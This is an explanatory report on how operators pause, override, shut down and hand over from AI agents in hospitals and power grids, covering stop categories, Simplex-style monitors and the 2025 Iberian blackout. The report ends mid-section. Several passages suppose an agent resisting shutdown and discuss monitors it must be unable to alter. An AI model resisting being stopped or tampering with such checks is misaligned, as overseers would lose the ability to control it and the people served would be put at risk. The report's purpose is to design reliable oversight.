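# Interruptibility and shutdown of AI agents in hospitals and power grids

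## AI agents in hospitals and power grids, and the ways to stop them

An AI system is interruptible if people can pause it, redirect it, stop it or undo what it has done. A chatbot is very easy to interrupt because the user can close the window. Interruptibility is harder to ensure when the system runs part of a service that other people rely on, such as a hospital's medication orders or the second-by-second balancing of an electricity grid.

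Two separate problems can arise when operators stop an AI agent in a hospital or power grid. The service may get worse or fail without the agent, which can be dangerous even if the agent complies fully. The agent may also resist, even if the service doesn't depend on it, because it was designed or trained in a way that makes being stopped count as a loss. These problems need different remedies. Trained staff and paper charts prepare a hospital to work without the agent, but they don't prevent the agent from resisting.

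### Agents, objectives and policies

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards an objective, with little human involvement in each step. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus (a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors), write that earlier generative models produced text or images, whereas agents directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to. For example, a program that changes a patient's medication list is an agent, while one that only summarises the patient's history barely qualifies.

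The agent's *objective* is what its choices tend to bring about, whether designers wrote it down or training produced it. The objective that training produces can differ from the written one. For example, a hospital might ask for short waits for a bed and get a program that closes bed requests quickly, even if the patients are still waiting.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. An engineer can write one by hand, such as "if grid frequency falls below 59.9 hertz, discharge the battery", or the agent can learn one. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes the usual learning method, reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards or penalties, and learns to maximise its total reward over time. For a battery, the situation might be the grid's frequency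 and the charge remaining, the action a power output, and the reward a payment for keeping frequency near its target. The learned policy then assigns an output to every combination of frequency and charge, including combinations that no engineer considered.

An *adaptive agent* changes its behaviour with experience after release, through further training, memory or updated data. A language model that keeps notes between sessions is adaptive even if nobody retrains it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent that accumulates information in this way may drift from the behaviour its testers approved. They cite work at Shanghai AI Lab in which specific incidents in an agent's experience degraded its safety behaviour.

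### Three levels of authority

An agent that *advises* produces a forecast, summary or recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent that *acts after approval* prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees; engineers call this "human in the loop". An agent that *acts unless overridden* acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in; engineers call this "human on the loop".

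The distinction between approving an agent's actions and being able to override them is less clear than it looks. According to Bengio and colleagues, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both named a core vulnerability called approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation prompts begin to accept them without scrutiny. A doctor who confirms forty prepared orders in a minute has formally approved each one, but in practice the agent acted and the doctor had a chance to object.

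Some agents act too quickly for a person to approve each decision. An agent that corrects grid frequency every four seconds, for example, must act unless someone overrides it.

### What hospitals use

Most AI in hospital record systems is advisory. By August 2026, more than 300 healthcare organisations were using record summaries from Epic, the company with the largest share of the acute-care records market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). A newer Epic product, Ergo Visit, suggests topics for an appointment and shows how similar patients fared under different treatments. Only one health system, Ochsner Health, and five physicians elsewhere were using it, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). Epic's main rival, Oracle, has extended its agent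 to nurses on inpatient wards, where it summarises histories and fills in charts by voice, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*.

Hospital agents now also act after approval, mainly in documentation and orders. Epic's charting tool listens to a consultation, drafts the note and, as TechTarget reported, queues up orders. The clinician then reviews the note and orders. Oracle (2026) announced in August that its agent suggests charge codes, which clinicians confirm before submission, and that a related feature creates orders automatically. At this level of authority, orders pose a serious clinical risk because a wrong one missed in review reaches a patient.

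The clearest current example of an agent acting by itself in hospital software is clerical. PolyAI (2026), which sells telephone agents, says its product has rescheduled appointments directly in Epic for PDS Health, a group of more than 1,100 dental and medical practices, since June 2026. Staff take over when a caller needs more help. This is a vendor's account of its own product, though a wrongly moved dental appointment is easy to notice and fix. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* says the company's billing agent will "over time" complete coding sessions and submit insurance appeals independently, within limits that each organisation sets. In October, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported on a more ambitious idea, which is still a proposal.

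Agents are less advanced in bed management. The closest deployed example in Epic's August announcements is an agent at ECU Health, a hospital group, that summarises requests to transfer patients but does not assign beds. Epic estimates that it saves 20 hours a week. ECU Health built it with Agent Factory, a platform that lets hospitals make their own agents without writing code. Fierce Healthcare reported that early adopters were using the platform and that Epic would release it widely in 2027. After that, much of what hospital agents are allowed to do will depend on choices at individual hospitals, which are harder to survey than a vendor's catalogue.

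Closed-loop medical devices are an older and narrower exception. Automated insulin pumps, which patients have worn for years, read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose every few minutes without human approval. They run a specialised control algorithm within fixed dose limits and have no access to patient records or bed assignments.

*Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) cites a Microsoft study of December 2025 in which only 3% of surveyed health-system leaders were actively deploying agentic AI, while about 75% were running pilots or exploring it. The 3% has probably risen since the launches of 2026. Epic said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers used its AI, which is consistent with the low figure for agents because most of what those customers use summarises or drafts.

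### What grid operators use

Grid operators automated their fastest decisions long before machine learning. Automatic generation control, a conventional program that sends power stations new output targets every few seconds, has run for decades on equations that engineers wrote and can inspect. Using a learning agent to set those targets would be new.

In Texas, the machine-learning tools that the grid operator ERCOT reports using or developing are all advisory. As of August 2025, two were in operation, one forecasting how full the grid's batteries will be and the other forecasting demand from large flexible consumers. Both update hourly and look up to a week ahead, with the nearest two hours in five-minute steps. A third tool, in development, searches for faulty prices in the real-time market, where some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months under the existing rule-based checks.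 ERCOT's white paper lists frequency control, voltage control, battery dispatch and restoration after a blackout as possible uses for reinforcement learning across the industry. The candidates it lists for ERCOT's own operations are mostly forecasting and anomaly detection. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done.

Operator support has gone furthest in research. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* presents two tools from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States. The first, eGridGPT, combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid to recommend actions to control-room staff. The second helps with surges of alarms, which can reach a thousand an hour. In an example on the slides, the operator asks about an event and the tool offers steps, such as restarting a failed communications link or changing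 the output of generators. Each step has a yes-or-no prompt, so the tool is designed to act after the operator approves. Kroposki shows full automation of the simulation and its orchestration as the next step.

PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, was similarly cautious a year before ERCOT's white paper. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes experiments whose potential "will not be fully realized overnight". Private battery owners, some of whom run automated bidding and dispatch software, publish less than system operators, so a count based on the operators' papers may be low.

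AI agents with high authority are still rare in hospitals and power grids. Hospitals let agents handle appointments on their own, and in grid operators' published work, agents appear only in forecasting, trials and lists of possible uses.

### Two invented cases

Few such agents exist, so two invented ones will serve as test cases. Each combines functions that vendors already sell or that engineers have proposed.

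The *hospital agent* works across a large hospital's record system. It reconciles records by comparing the medication lists from a patient's family doctor, earlier hospital stays and current ward, and merging them into one. It also queues medication orders, each with a start time, and assigns beds. Its authority varies by task. A doctor must approve its medication orders, but it reconciles records and assigns beds unless overridden, and a bed manager can change any bed assignment. It is adaptive because it keeps notes on how each ward works.

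The *grid agent* sets the output of a large battery and adjusts generation at several power stations every four seconds to keep frequency close to 60 hertz. Operators watch it from a control room and can override it. The agent learned its policy in a simulator and continues to train on operating data.

### Kinds of stop

An instruction to "stop the agent" could mean any of the following.

| Kind of stop | What staff do | Hospital agent | Grid agent |
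|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Suspend new actions but keep the agent ready to resume | It assigns no beds while staff check a suspected mix-up | It sends no new targets for ten minutes |
| Overriding | Replace a decision while the agent keeps running | A bed manager moves one patient to another ward | An operator sets the battery's output to zero |
| Shutting down | End the agent's operation, with no assumption that it will resume | Staff take over records, orders and beds | A simpler controller or the operators take over |
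| Revoking access | Cancel the credentials through which the agent acts | It may still run but cannot write to the record | It may still compute targets, but the battery's controller rejects them |
| Reversing | Undo the effects of earlier actions | Staff cancel orders and separate wrongly merged records | Operators restore the earlier generation schedule |

Pausing and overriding are both *interruptions*, after which the agent may continue. An agent that is still running can undo an override, which matters most for fast agents. If the operator sets the battery to zero while the grid agent is running, the agent will replace that setting with a new target within four seconds unless the control system locks the operator's value.

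Shutdown has a different gap, which is that it does not cancel orders the agent has already prepared. Suppose that at 02:00 the hospital agent queues a blood thinner for a patient, with the first dose due at 06:00, and a doctor approves it ten minutes later. At 03:00 staff discover that the agent has merged the records of two people with the same name, and they shut it down. The agent stops, but the order stays in the hospital's ordering system, which handles it like any other approved order. At 06:00 it appears on a nurse's worklist, and the wrong patient receives the drug. To prevent this, someone has to find every order that the agent prepared from the merged record and cancel it before it falls due. If the drug has already been given, the patient needs treatment.

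The grid agent's instructions can also remain in effect after it stops. If the agent last instructed the battery to discharge at 80 megawatts, and the battery holds 60 megawatt-hours, it may keep discharging for 45 minutes after the agent stops, until it is empty. This depends on whether engineers configured the battery's own controller to hold the last target or revert to a default when signals cease. Official advice on fallback, meaning the people or simpler systems that take over, covers that choice.

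For this reason Bengio and colleagues include reversal in their definition of interruptibility, alongside pausing, redirecting and stopping. They hold whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for reversing its effects, which may be the hospital, the software platform or both. One method they collect, proposed by Google Cloud, is to bundle an agent's actions into units that staff can reverse together. For the merged record, one such unit would contain the merge and every order that followed from it. The method works only in systems that keep such a log, and agents are gaining access to more systems. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that Epic's agents can now perform tasks in other companies' applications. An order or message that has left the record system has to be cancelled separately wherever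 it went.

Revoking an agent's access also helps stop it, since it may have started background tasks or secondary agents that keep running after the main process ends. Bengio and colleagues list steps for retiring an agent safely, including revoking credentials, ending those tasks and preserving evidence for an audit, but they leave the subject to future research. The sequence matters because if the only list of pending orders is in the hospital agent's memory, staff who delete the agent first won't know which orders to cancel.

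An agent's memory also complicates pausing it. While the hospital agent is paused, staff may separate the two patients' records by hand, but the agent may still have notes that the two are one person, and it can merge the records again when it resumes. Staff therefore have to reverse what an adaptive agent has learned as well as what it has done. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers build checkpoints from which staff can restore an agent's memory to an earlier state.

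## Safe states, fallback control and handover

Shutting down an agent is safe only if it leaves the hospital or grid in a safe condition. Operators can shut down a grid agent correctly, revoke its credentials and save its memory, and still face a blackout if nothing else is correcting frequency. Before an agent starts work, its operators need to decide what condition the service should be in after the agent stops, and who or what will keep it there.

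### What makes a state safe

A *safe state* is a condition in which the hospital or grid can remain without unacceptable harm once the agent has stopped. Operators have to specify how long it can remain there and what level of harm is unacceptable. For example, a hospital can go an hour without new bed assignments while patients wait in the emergency department, but by evening the department may have no room for the next ambulance. Most hospitals would accept longer waits during a stop, but none should accept a missed dose of insulin.

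Many machines, such as bench saws, are safe when they are off. An escalator nearly is, but pressing its stop button without cause can injure riders, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems. Engineers call a machine *fail-safe* if it goes to a harmless state when something breaks. A hospital ventilator cannot be turned off harmlessly while a patient depends on it, and neither can frequency control in a power grid. For these, engineers aim for *fail-operational* design, in which the function continues after a fault, usually because a second device takes over.

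The hospital agent has functions of both kinds. Merging the old medication lists of a patient due for surgery next month can wait, but tonight's drug orders can't. Its operators therefore need a safe state for each function, and perhaps a separate switch for each. (AI laws also use the phrase "safe state", mostly without saying what counts as one, as a later section describes.)

### Stop categories for machines

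The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, gives them in brief:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a stop in an orderly way and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a stop and leaves the power on.

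If a robot arm is swinging a tray of glass across a workshop, a category 0 stop cuts power to its motors mid-swing. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls this an uncontrolled stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm before losing power. After a category 2 stop, the arm is still but its motors stay powered, so it is ready to continue. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger, while category 2 is only for changing the operating mode. According to Schneider Electric, the stops a machine needs depend on its function and on a risk assessment.

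The standard's categories are meant for machines but carry over to agents fairly well. Immediately killing the hospital agent's process and revoking its credentials resembles category 0. Letting it finish its current order and list its unfinished work before it loses access resembles category 1. Pausing it with its credentials intact resembles category 2. The rule against using category 2 when there is danger is sensible for agents too, because a software fault or a mistaken click could restart the paused agent while it still has access.

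Category 1 looks best for most agents, but it requires the system that carries out the stop to keep working properly until the stop is complete, as the motors that slow the robot arm must. If staff are stopping an agent because it has malfunctioned or may resist, they can't rely on it to shut down in an orderly way, so something other than the agent must be able to do this.

### Ordered and coordinated shutdowns

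Perez separates the simple stop of an escalator from the *sequenced* stop of a process plant and the *networked* stop of a railway.

Operators have to shut down a process plant in sequence because some parts keep others safe. In a chemical reactor where the reaction gives off heat, they first close the feed, then keep the cooling water and stirrer running until the mixture has cooled, and only then switch off the pumps. Cutting power to the whole plant at once would stop the cooling as well as the feed, and the material already in the vessel would keep heating itself. The chemistry determines the order, so engineers can write and test the sequence in advance.

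On a network, a stop in one place changes conditions elsewhere. A halted train is safe only if signals hold back the train behind it. A generator that disconnects from the grid is safe from its disturbances, but the remaining generators have to carry its load. Whoever stops the grid agent therefore has to coordinate with the battery's owner, the power stations and perhaps the operator of the neighbouring grid.

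### Two illustrative grid stops

The time a fallback has to act depends heavily on what the equipment does when the agent's signals stop. These two examples use invented figures but standard arithmetic.

In the first stop, the agent freezes and its last settings stay in force. The battery and power stations hold their output while demand climbs by 50 megawatts a minute. After ten minutes the grid is 500 megawatts short. It keeps working because power stations have governors, devices that raise output when the machine slows down, and because some motors draw less power as frequency falls. Suppose that these effects together make up 2,000 megawatts for every hertz of fall. Frequency then settles at the point where they cover the shortfall:

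500 MW / 2,000 MW per Hz = 0.25 Hz below normal

On the grid agent's 60-hertz system, that is 59.75 hertz. If demand keeps climbing, frequency drops by another 0.025 hertz each minute while the governors have reserve left. If automatic schemes start cutting off customers at 59.5 hertz, operators have 20 minutes from the freeze. That is long enough to restart automatic generation control, the conventional program that the agent replaced, or to telephone the power stations. But operators have to notice the freeze first, and frozen targets look much like ordinary ones on a screen.

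The second stop takes place on a 50-hertz grid where the agent directs 1.2 gigawatts of batteries, all discharging. Operators revoke its access, and the batteries' controllers treat the lost signal as a fault and disconnect. For the first moments, the missing power comes out of the spinning rotors of power stations, which slow down as they give up energy. Suppose that the rotors store 120 gigawatt-seconds, enough to supply 120 gigawatts for one second. Stored energy varies with the square of speed, so giving up 2% of the energy slows the rotors by about 1%. This is the source of the 2 in the formula:

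rate of fall = frequency × lost power / (2 × stored energy) = 50 × 1.2 / (2 × 120) = 0.25 Hz per second

If nothing responds, frequency falls by 1 hertz in four seconds, from 50 to 49 hertz. An energy calculation gives the same result, since the rotors supply 4.8 gigawatt-seconds in that time, and losing this 4% of their stored energy lowers frequency by 2%. In practice, governors and other batteries begin to respond within the four seconds and slow the fall. Still, automatic schemes in continental Europe start to disconnect customers at roughly 49 hertz, and no operator can diagnose a fault in four seconds.

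The first stop lowers frequency by 0.25 hertz in ten minutes, and the second does so in one second. Operators can avoid both drops by changing what the batteries do by default when the signal disappears. Each battery could measure frequency itself and raise or lower its output by a fixed rule. Or, if the batteries have to come off the grid, they could do the equivalent of a category 1 stop, reducing their output by 120 megawatts a minute for ten minutes while other stations take over.

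### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25.6 gigawatts of load and Portugal 5.9, all of the national demand in each country. A 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and generators disconnecting. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the panel's conclusions in March. None of the listed factors involves AI. The blackout is relevant here because it shows how long a real cascade and recovery took.

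The grid collapsed because voltage rose too high. Operators manage voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth on an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. The first large loss of supply came at 12:32:57 local time, when overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer in the Granada region that was feeding 355 megawatts into the grid. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that voltage on the transmission side was then 417.9 kilovolts, well under Spain's upper limit of 435.

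The next two losses came 19 and 20 seconds later, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026): 727 megawatts in Badajoz and then 928 megawatts spread over five provinces. Including smaller losses, Spain had lost 2.5 gigawatts by 12:33:18. Generators that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose and more generators disconnected. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco opened. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first loss, the Iberian system had collapsed completely.

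Overvoltage protection disconnects equipment to save it. Disconnection is a safe state for a single solar farm or transformer, but dozens of disconnections together were disastrous for the grid. The panel also found that many protection settings did not comply with the rules or did not suit the system's needs.

Two fallbacks failed to stop the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Both countries have automatic schemes that disconnect customers when frequency falls. These activated, but ENTSO-E states that they could not stop the blackout because it was an overvoltage event. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. The other fallback was a set of shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff, who switch the reactors by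 hand, had no time to connect the rest.

The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that a lack of stored rotational energy did not cause the collapse, so the event is not an example of the rotor calculation above. An operator who had prepared only for falling frequency would have had the wrong fallback ready.

Recovery took most of a day. ENTSO-E (2025) published a preliminary timeline within two weeks:

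| Local time | Step in the restoration |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France live again |
| 13:04 | Connection with Morocco live again |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese power stations start without outside supply, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal live again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid restored |

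By 07:00, 99.95% of Spanish demand had been restored, according to the country's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Restoring the Spanish transmission grid took roughly 2,000 times as long as losing it. The Portuguese stations needed several attempts even though they had *black-start* equipment, which lets a power station start without grid electricity. The panel's recommendations on restoration include testing that equipment.

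### A hospital stop with orders half written

In a hospital, the harm from a bad stop arrives more slowly, and staff can easily miss it. Suppose a patient with type 1 diabetes is on an insulin drip, and a doctor wants to move her to injections. Staff have to give the first injection before the drip ends, because the drip's effect wears off within minutes and a patient with no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. The hospital agent prepares two orders, one to give an injection at 14:00 and one to end the drip at 16:00. The doctor approves both at 13:30.

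The agent files the order to end the drip. Before it can order the injection, staff shut it down because of a fault on another ward. They kill the process and revoke its credentials, which is in effect a category 0 stop.

At 14:00 no injection appears on the nurse's worklist. The nurse sees no warning, because the ordering system has no record that anyone meant to order the injection. At 16:00 a valid, doctor-approved instruction to stop the drip appears, and the nurse follows it. The doctor remembers approving both orders. Unless somebody happens to ask why a diabetic patient has no insulin due, the first sign of trouble may be her blood test that evening.

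The same shutdown causes other problems. Orders awaiting a doctor's approval stay in the queue, but nobody updates them, so at 17:00 a doctor may approve a potassium dose that the agent calculated from a morning blood test. The agent may also have had a note to check another patient's kidney function at 18:00 and lower an antibiotic dose if the result was poor. Because that note was in the agent's memory, the check doesn't happen.

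Software engineers can partly fix the half-written change by bundling the two orders into an *atomic transaction*, which the ordering system carries out completely or not at all. The patient's drip would then have continued. But cancelling both orders is only safe if the existing treatment is safe. If the agent was replacing a drug because the patient is allergic to it, a cancelled transaction leaves her on that drug. Bundling is also difficult when one order goes to the hospital's own system and the other to an outside pharmacy.

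An orderly stop would have avoided the problem here, since the agent needed only another second to file the injection. It would have been wrong for the merged patient records described earlier, where every further order could have gone to the wrong person. Whether staff should let the agent finish or cut it off depends on why they are stopping it, and they may not know that when they have to act.

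### An independent controller with a verified range

Handover is the transfer of control, and the information needed to exercise it, from the agent to the fallback. For physical systems, the best-developed method is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues created in the 1990s so that engineers could run advanced control software without proving it correct.

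A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that performs modestly but engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first work out the simple controller's *recoverable range*, which is the set of all conditions from which it can keep the system within safety limits despite disturbances up to a stated size. The monitor checks each command from the complex controller before it takes effect, and lets it through only if the system would still be inside the recoverable range at the end of the next cycle under any disturbance up to that size. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over at once.

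The grid agent could serve as the complex controller. Suppose its fallback is a fixed rule that discharges the battery when frequency is low, and that gas turbines need 15 minutes to start. The battery can deliver 80 megawatts, so the fallback needs 20 megawatt-hours in reserve to cover those 15 minutes, and the recoverable range starts at that level of charge. If the battery holds 20.05 megawatt-hours and the agent commands full output, four seconds at 80 megawatts would use about 0.09 megawatt-hours and leave 19.96. The monitor therefore blocks the command and switches to the fixed rule, without having to assess the agent's reason for it.

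As long as the monitor keeps the battery inside the recoverable range, operators can stop the agent at any moment, without its cooperation, and the fallback can take over safely.

This guarantee depends on several conditions. The monitor and the simple controller need their own sensors and their own path to the equipment, because a fallback that reads the agent's data will share its errors. The agent must be unable to change the monitor or the controller. Disturbances must stay within the size and type that engineers assumed. The Iberian load-shedding schemes operated as designed but failed because they were not designed to handle excess voltage.

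Hospitals have no close equivalent. A program can check that a dose is within limits or keep existing orders running for a few hours, but no simple verified rule can decide what a new patient needs. People therefore have to be the fallback for most of the hospital agent's work, and they need more preparation than a program does.

### Reducing authority in stages

When there is time, operators can withdraw the agent's authority step by step and check how well the fallback works. In the hospital, the agent could first propose bed assignments for a bed manager to approve instead of making them itself. If the bed managers keep up, operators can limit the agent to giving advice, and then stop it. Staff could do this one ward at a time, starting with a quiet one.

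The grid agent acts too quickly for people to approve each action, so its operators could instead reduce the battery output it controls in steps, from 80 megawatts to 40 and then to 20, while the conventional program takes over the difference. If frequency starts to drift at 40 megawatts, the operators can fix the conventional program before it has to carry the full load.

Staging leaves a suspect agent with some authority for longer. It suits planned maintenance and slow declines in performance, but when an agent is actively causing harm, operators need the immediate stop and a fallback that is already running.

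### Transferring pending work

The fallback also needs to know what the agent was in the middle of doing.

| What passes over | Hospital agent | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions still in force | Approved orders with future start times | Current targets for the battery and each power station |
| Unfinished work | Orders awaiting approval, and changes half made | Generators partway through a change in output |
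| Plans in the agent's memory | Check kidney function at 18:00, then adjust the dose | Keep the battery half full for the evening peak |
| Known exceptions | Two patients on one ward with the same name | A station that responds more slowly than its data sheet states |

The agent should keep this list continuously updated in a place where staff can still read it after the agent is stopped. The handover is complete only when a named person has accepted responsibility for each item, even if the list contains 200 pending orders. As the insulin order shows, the list has to include what the agent intended to do as well as what it has filed.

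A handover between controllers also needs to keep the output continuous. If the conventional program starts from its default of zero while the battery is supplying 80 megawatts, the switch removes 80 megawatts from the grid. Engineers avoid this with *bumpless transfer*, in which the new controller starts from the current output and changes it gradually.

Returning control to an agent needs as much care as taking it away. While the hospital agent is off, nurses give drugs and record them on paper. If the agent resumes before anyone has entered those doses, it may treat them as missed and queue them again.

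### Manual procedures and practice runs

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, lists manual control among the features that a new control-room tool must have before operators will accept it. It also describes how hard manual work becomes in an emergency, when staff face a surge of alarms and have to do several connected tasks in the right order, each with its own time limit.

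Some of these tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform one in an entire career, yet has to remain able to do it, as Cassiadoro and colleagues note. North American reliability rules therefore require grid operators to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and to check, through a training programme, that staff can perform each one. Running the grid without its AI agent would belong on such a list. (Skills also fade when an agent does the daily work, a problem that the next section takes up.)

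A practice run should test the kind of stop people fear, such as one at 02:00 on a full ward. Switching off the hospital agent at 10:00 on a Sunday, after a week's notice, reveals little about how that would go. Staff could stop the agent on one ward without warning, with a second team ready to step in, and measure how long it takes to find every pending order and how many doses are late. Grid operators can do most of this in a simulator. They can also let the conventional program run the grid for an hour each month to check that the fallback itself still works with the current mix of batteries and power stations.

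### The December 2025 guidance by CISA and partner agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most direct official advice on fallback for AI in physical systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes and equipment, such as substations and pumps. The voluntary guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

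For fallback, CISA and its partners mainly ask that every AI-enabled process have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control. They also ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below required performance or safety levels. They want operators to add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and incident plans, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI.

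For the battery that loses its signal, this advice would rule out both bad defaults, since holding the last target leaves nobody in control and disconnecting doesn't revert to anything. Switching to a local rule based on measured frequency, or to the conventional program, would satisfy it. The agencies leave the details to each operator and set no maximum time for the switch and no schedule for drills. So manual control would satisfy the wording of the guidance even where people can't act fast enough, as with Spain's reactors.

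Several other recommendations would make AI systems easier to stop. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them, so that they know what else will fail when the AI is stopped. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of human users and other machines, so that staff can find everything an agent did. Vendor contracts should specify when AI features can be turned off and give the operator that control. CISA and its partners also suggest asking whether a product can run without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud.

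The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The grid agent conflicts with the general direction of this advice, but the advice is not an outright ban. Where AI does change control logic, the guidance recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. A Simplex monitor would supply the thresholds and the alternative sensor readings.

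The guidance mostly does not cover the hospital agent, because a medication record is information technology and does not directly control a physical process. Patients still receive drugs on the agent's orders. A hospital that wanted equivalent rules would have to write them itself, starting with which orders should continue when the agent stops and which should lapse.

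## How dependence raises the cost of a shutdown

*Dependence* is how much a service gets worse when its operators remove the agent. It differs from usefulness, which compares the service now with the service before the agent arrived. Suppose patients waited four hours for a bed before a hospital installed the hospital agent, and wait two hours now. If staff had switched the agent off in its first month, waits would have gone back to about four hours. If they switch it off after three years, waits might rise to seven, because the hospital can no longer do the job without the agent as well as it used to. The agent still saves two hours compared with the wait before it was installed, but removing it would now add five hours instead of two.

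### How a service loses the ability to run without its agent

Staff lose practice when an agent does their work. Bed managers who place patients all day know which wards can take whom and which nurse to phone. After three years of correcting the agent twice a week, they are slower, and colleagues hired during that time have never done the job. CISA and its partner agencies list this loss of manual skill as a risk of AI in operational technology. They also warn that people who rely on AI can miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it, so staff who are out of practice may be slower to notice a fault and to take over.

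The hospital also stops maintaining what it no longer uses. It lets the licence for its old bed-management software lapse, and nobody updates the paper forms when wards move. On the grid, the conventional generation-control program may still be installed, but its settings are for the power stations of three years ago. Each saving is reasonable on its own, since idle software costs money and needs security updates.

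Other programs come to rely on the agent's outputs. The operating-theatre schedule may use its forecast of free beds, and the pharmacy may route its morning deliveries using the agent's bed plan. If staff stop the agent, drugs go to the wrong wards, even though nobody in the pharmacy thinks of themselves as using it.

Growth in workload is harder to reverse. A hospital that assigns beds faster can admit more patients, and it probably will. If five bed managers can place 100 patients a day and the agent places 160, the managers fall 60 short each day the agent is off, even if they have lost no skill. Training won't close that gap, so the hospital would need three more managers or fewer patients. A grid operator has the same problem if it connects extra solar farms because the grid agent can balance them every four seconds.

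An adaptive agent also learns things that nobody else has recorded. The hospital agent may have noted that one ward always discharges patients late on Fridays, and staff can export and read such notes. But the grid agent's knowledge of how each power station responds is spread across the weights of its policy, so operators cannot look it up.

None of this requires the agent to want anything, and a spreadsheet can create dependence in the same way.

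### The operator's stopping rule

Operators who suspect a fault usually can't be sure of it. Stopping the agent has a cost whether or not they are right, while leaving it running does damage only if they are right. A simple rule compares the two:

stop if p × D > C

Stopping the agent is justified when p > C/D, where p is the probability of a dangerous fault, D is the damage the fault would do if the agent kept running, and C is the cost of stopping, in the same units as D.

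Suppose a dangerous fault in an agent would cause damage of 1,000. If the stopping cost is 50, operators should stop the agent once they put the probability of such a fault above 5%. If dependence raises the stopping cost to 300, they should wait until that probability exceeds 30%. Two hospitals that each put it at 20% should therefore act differently, even though their agents are equally dangerous. The hospital with the lower stopping cost should stop its agent, while the other should keep its agent running and accept a one-in-five chance of a dangerous fault.

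The rule assumes that a stop prevents all of the damage, but in the earlier case of the merged patient records, approved orders stayed in force after the agent stopped. If stopping prevents only 600 of the 1,000, the thresholds rise to about 8% and 50%.

It also treats the decision as a choice between stopping immediately and never stopping, when operators can often investigate first. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault, stopping costs 300, and an hour of checking would show whether the fault is real. If never stopped, a real fault would do 1,000 in damage, 100 of it during that hour. Never stopping therefore has an expected cost of 100, compared with 300 for stopping immediately. Checking first has an expected cost of 10% × (100 + 300) = 40, so it is the best choice. Checking would be useless against a grid fault that does all its damage within seconds.

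Over months, delay hurts the operator because the cost of stopping rises. A hospital that puts off a stop when it costs 50 may later face a cost of 300 for the same stop. The rule doesn't account for this increase because it treats C as fixed.

The C/D threshold also doesn't account for whether harm can be reversed. Staff can restart an agent they stopped by mistake, so they have a reason to stop at a lower probability than C/D when leaving it running could cause permanent harm, such as a patient's death, and stopping it would mostly cause waiting and extra work. This reason is weaker when the stop itself could kill someone, which becomes more likely as dependence grows.

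No one seems to have published measurements of C for an AI agent in a hospital. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals that suddenly lost other computer systems.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 18 and 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled Windows computers around the world. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled its elective and non-emergency surgery, according to Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

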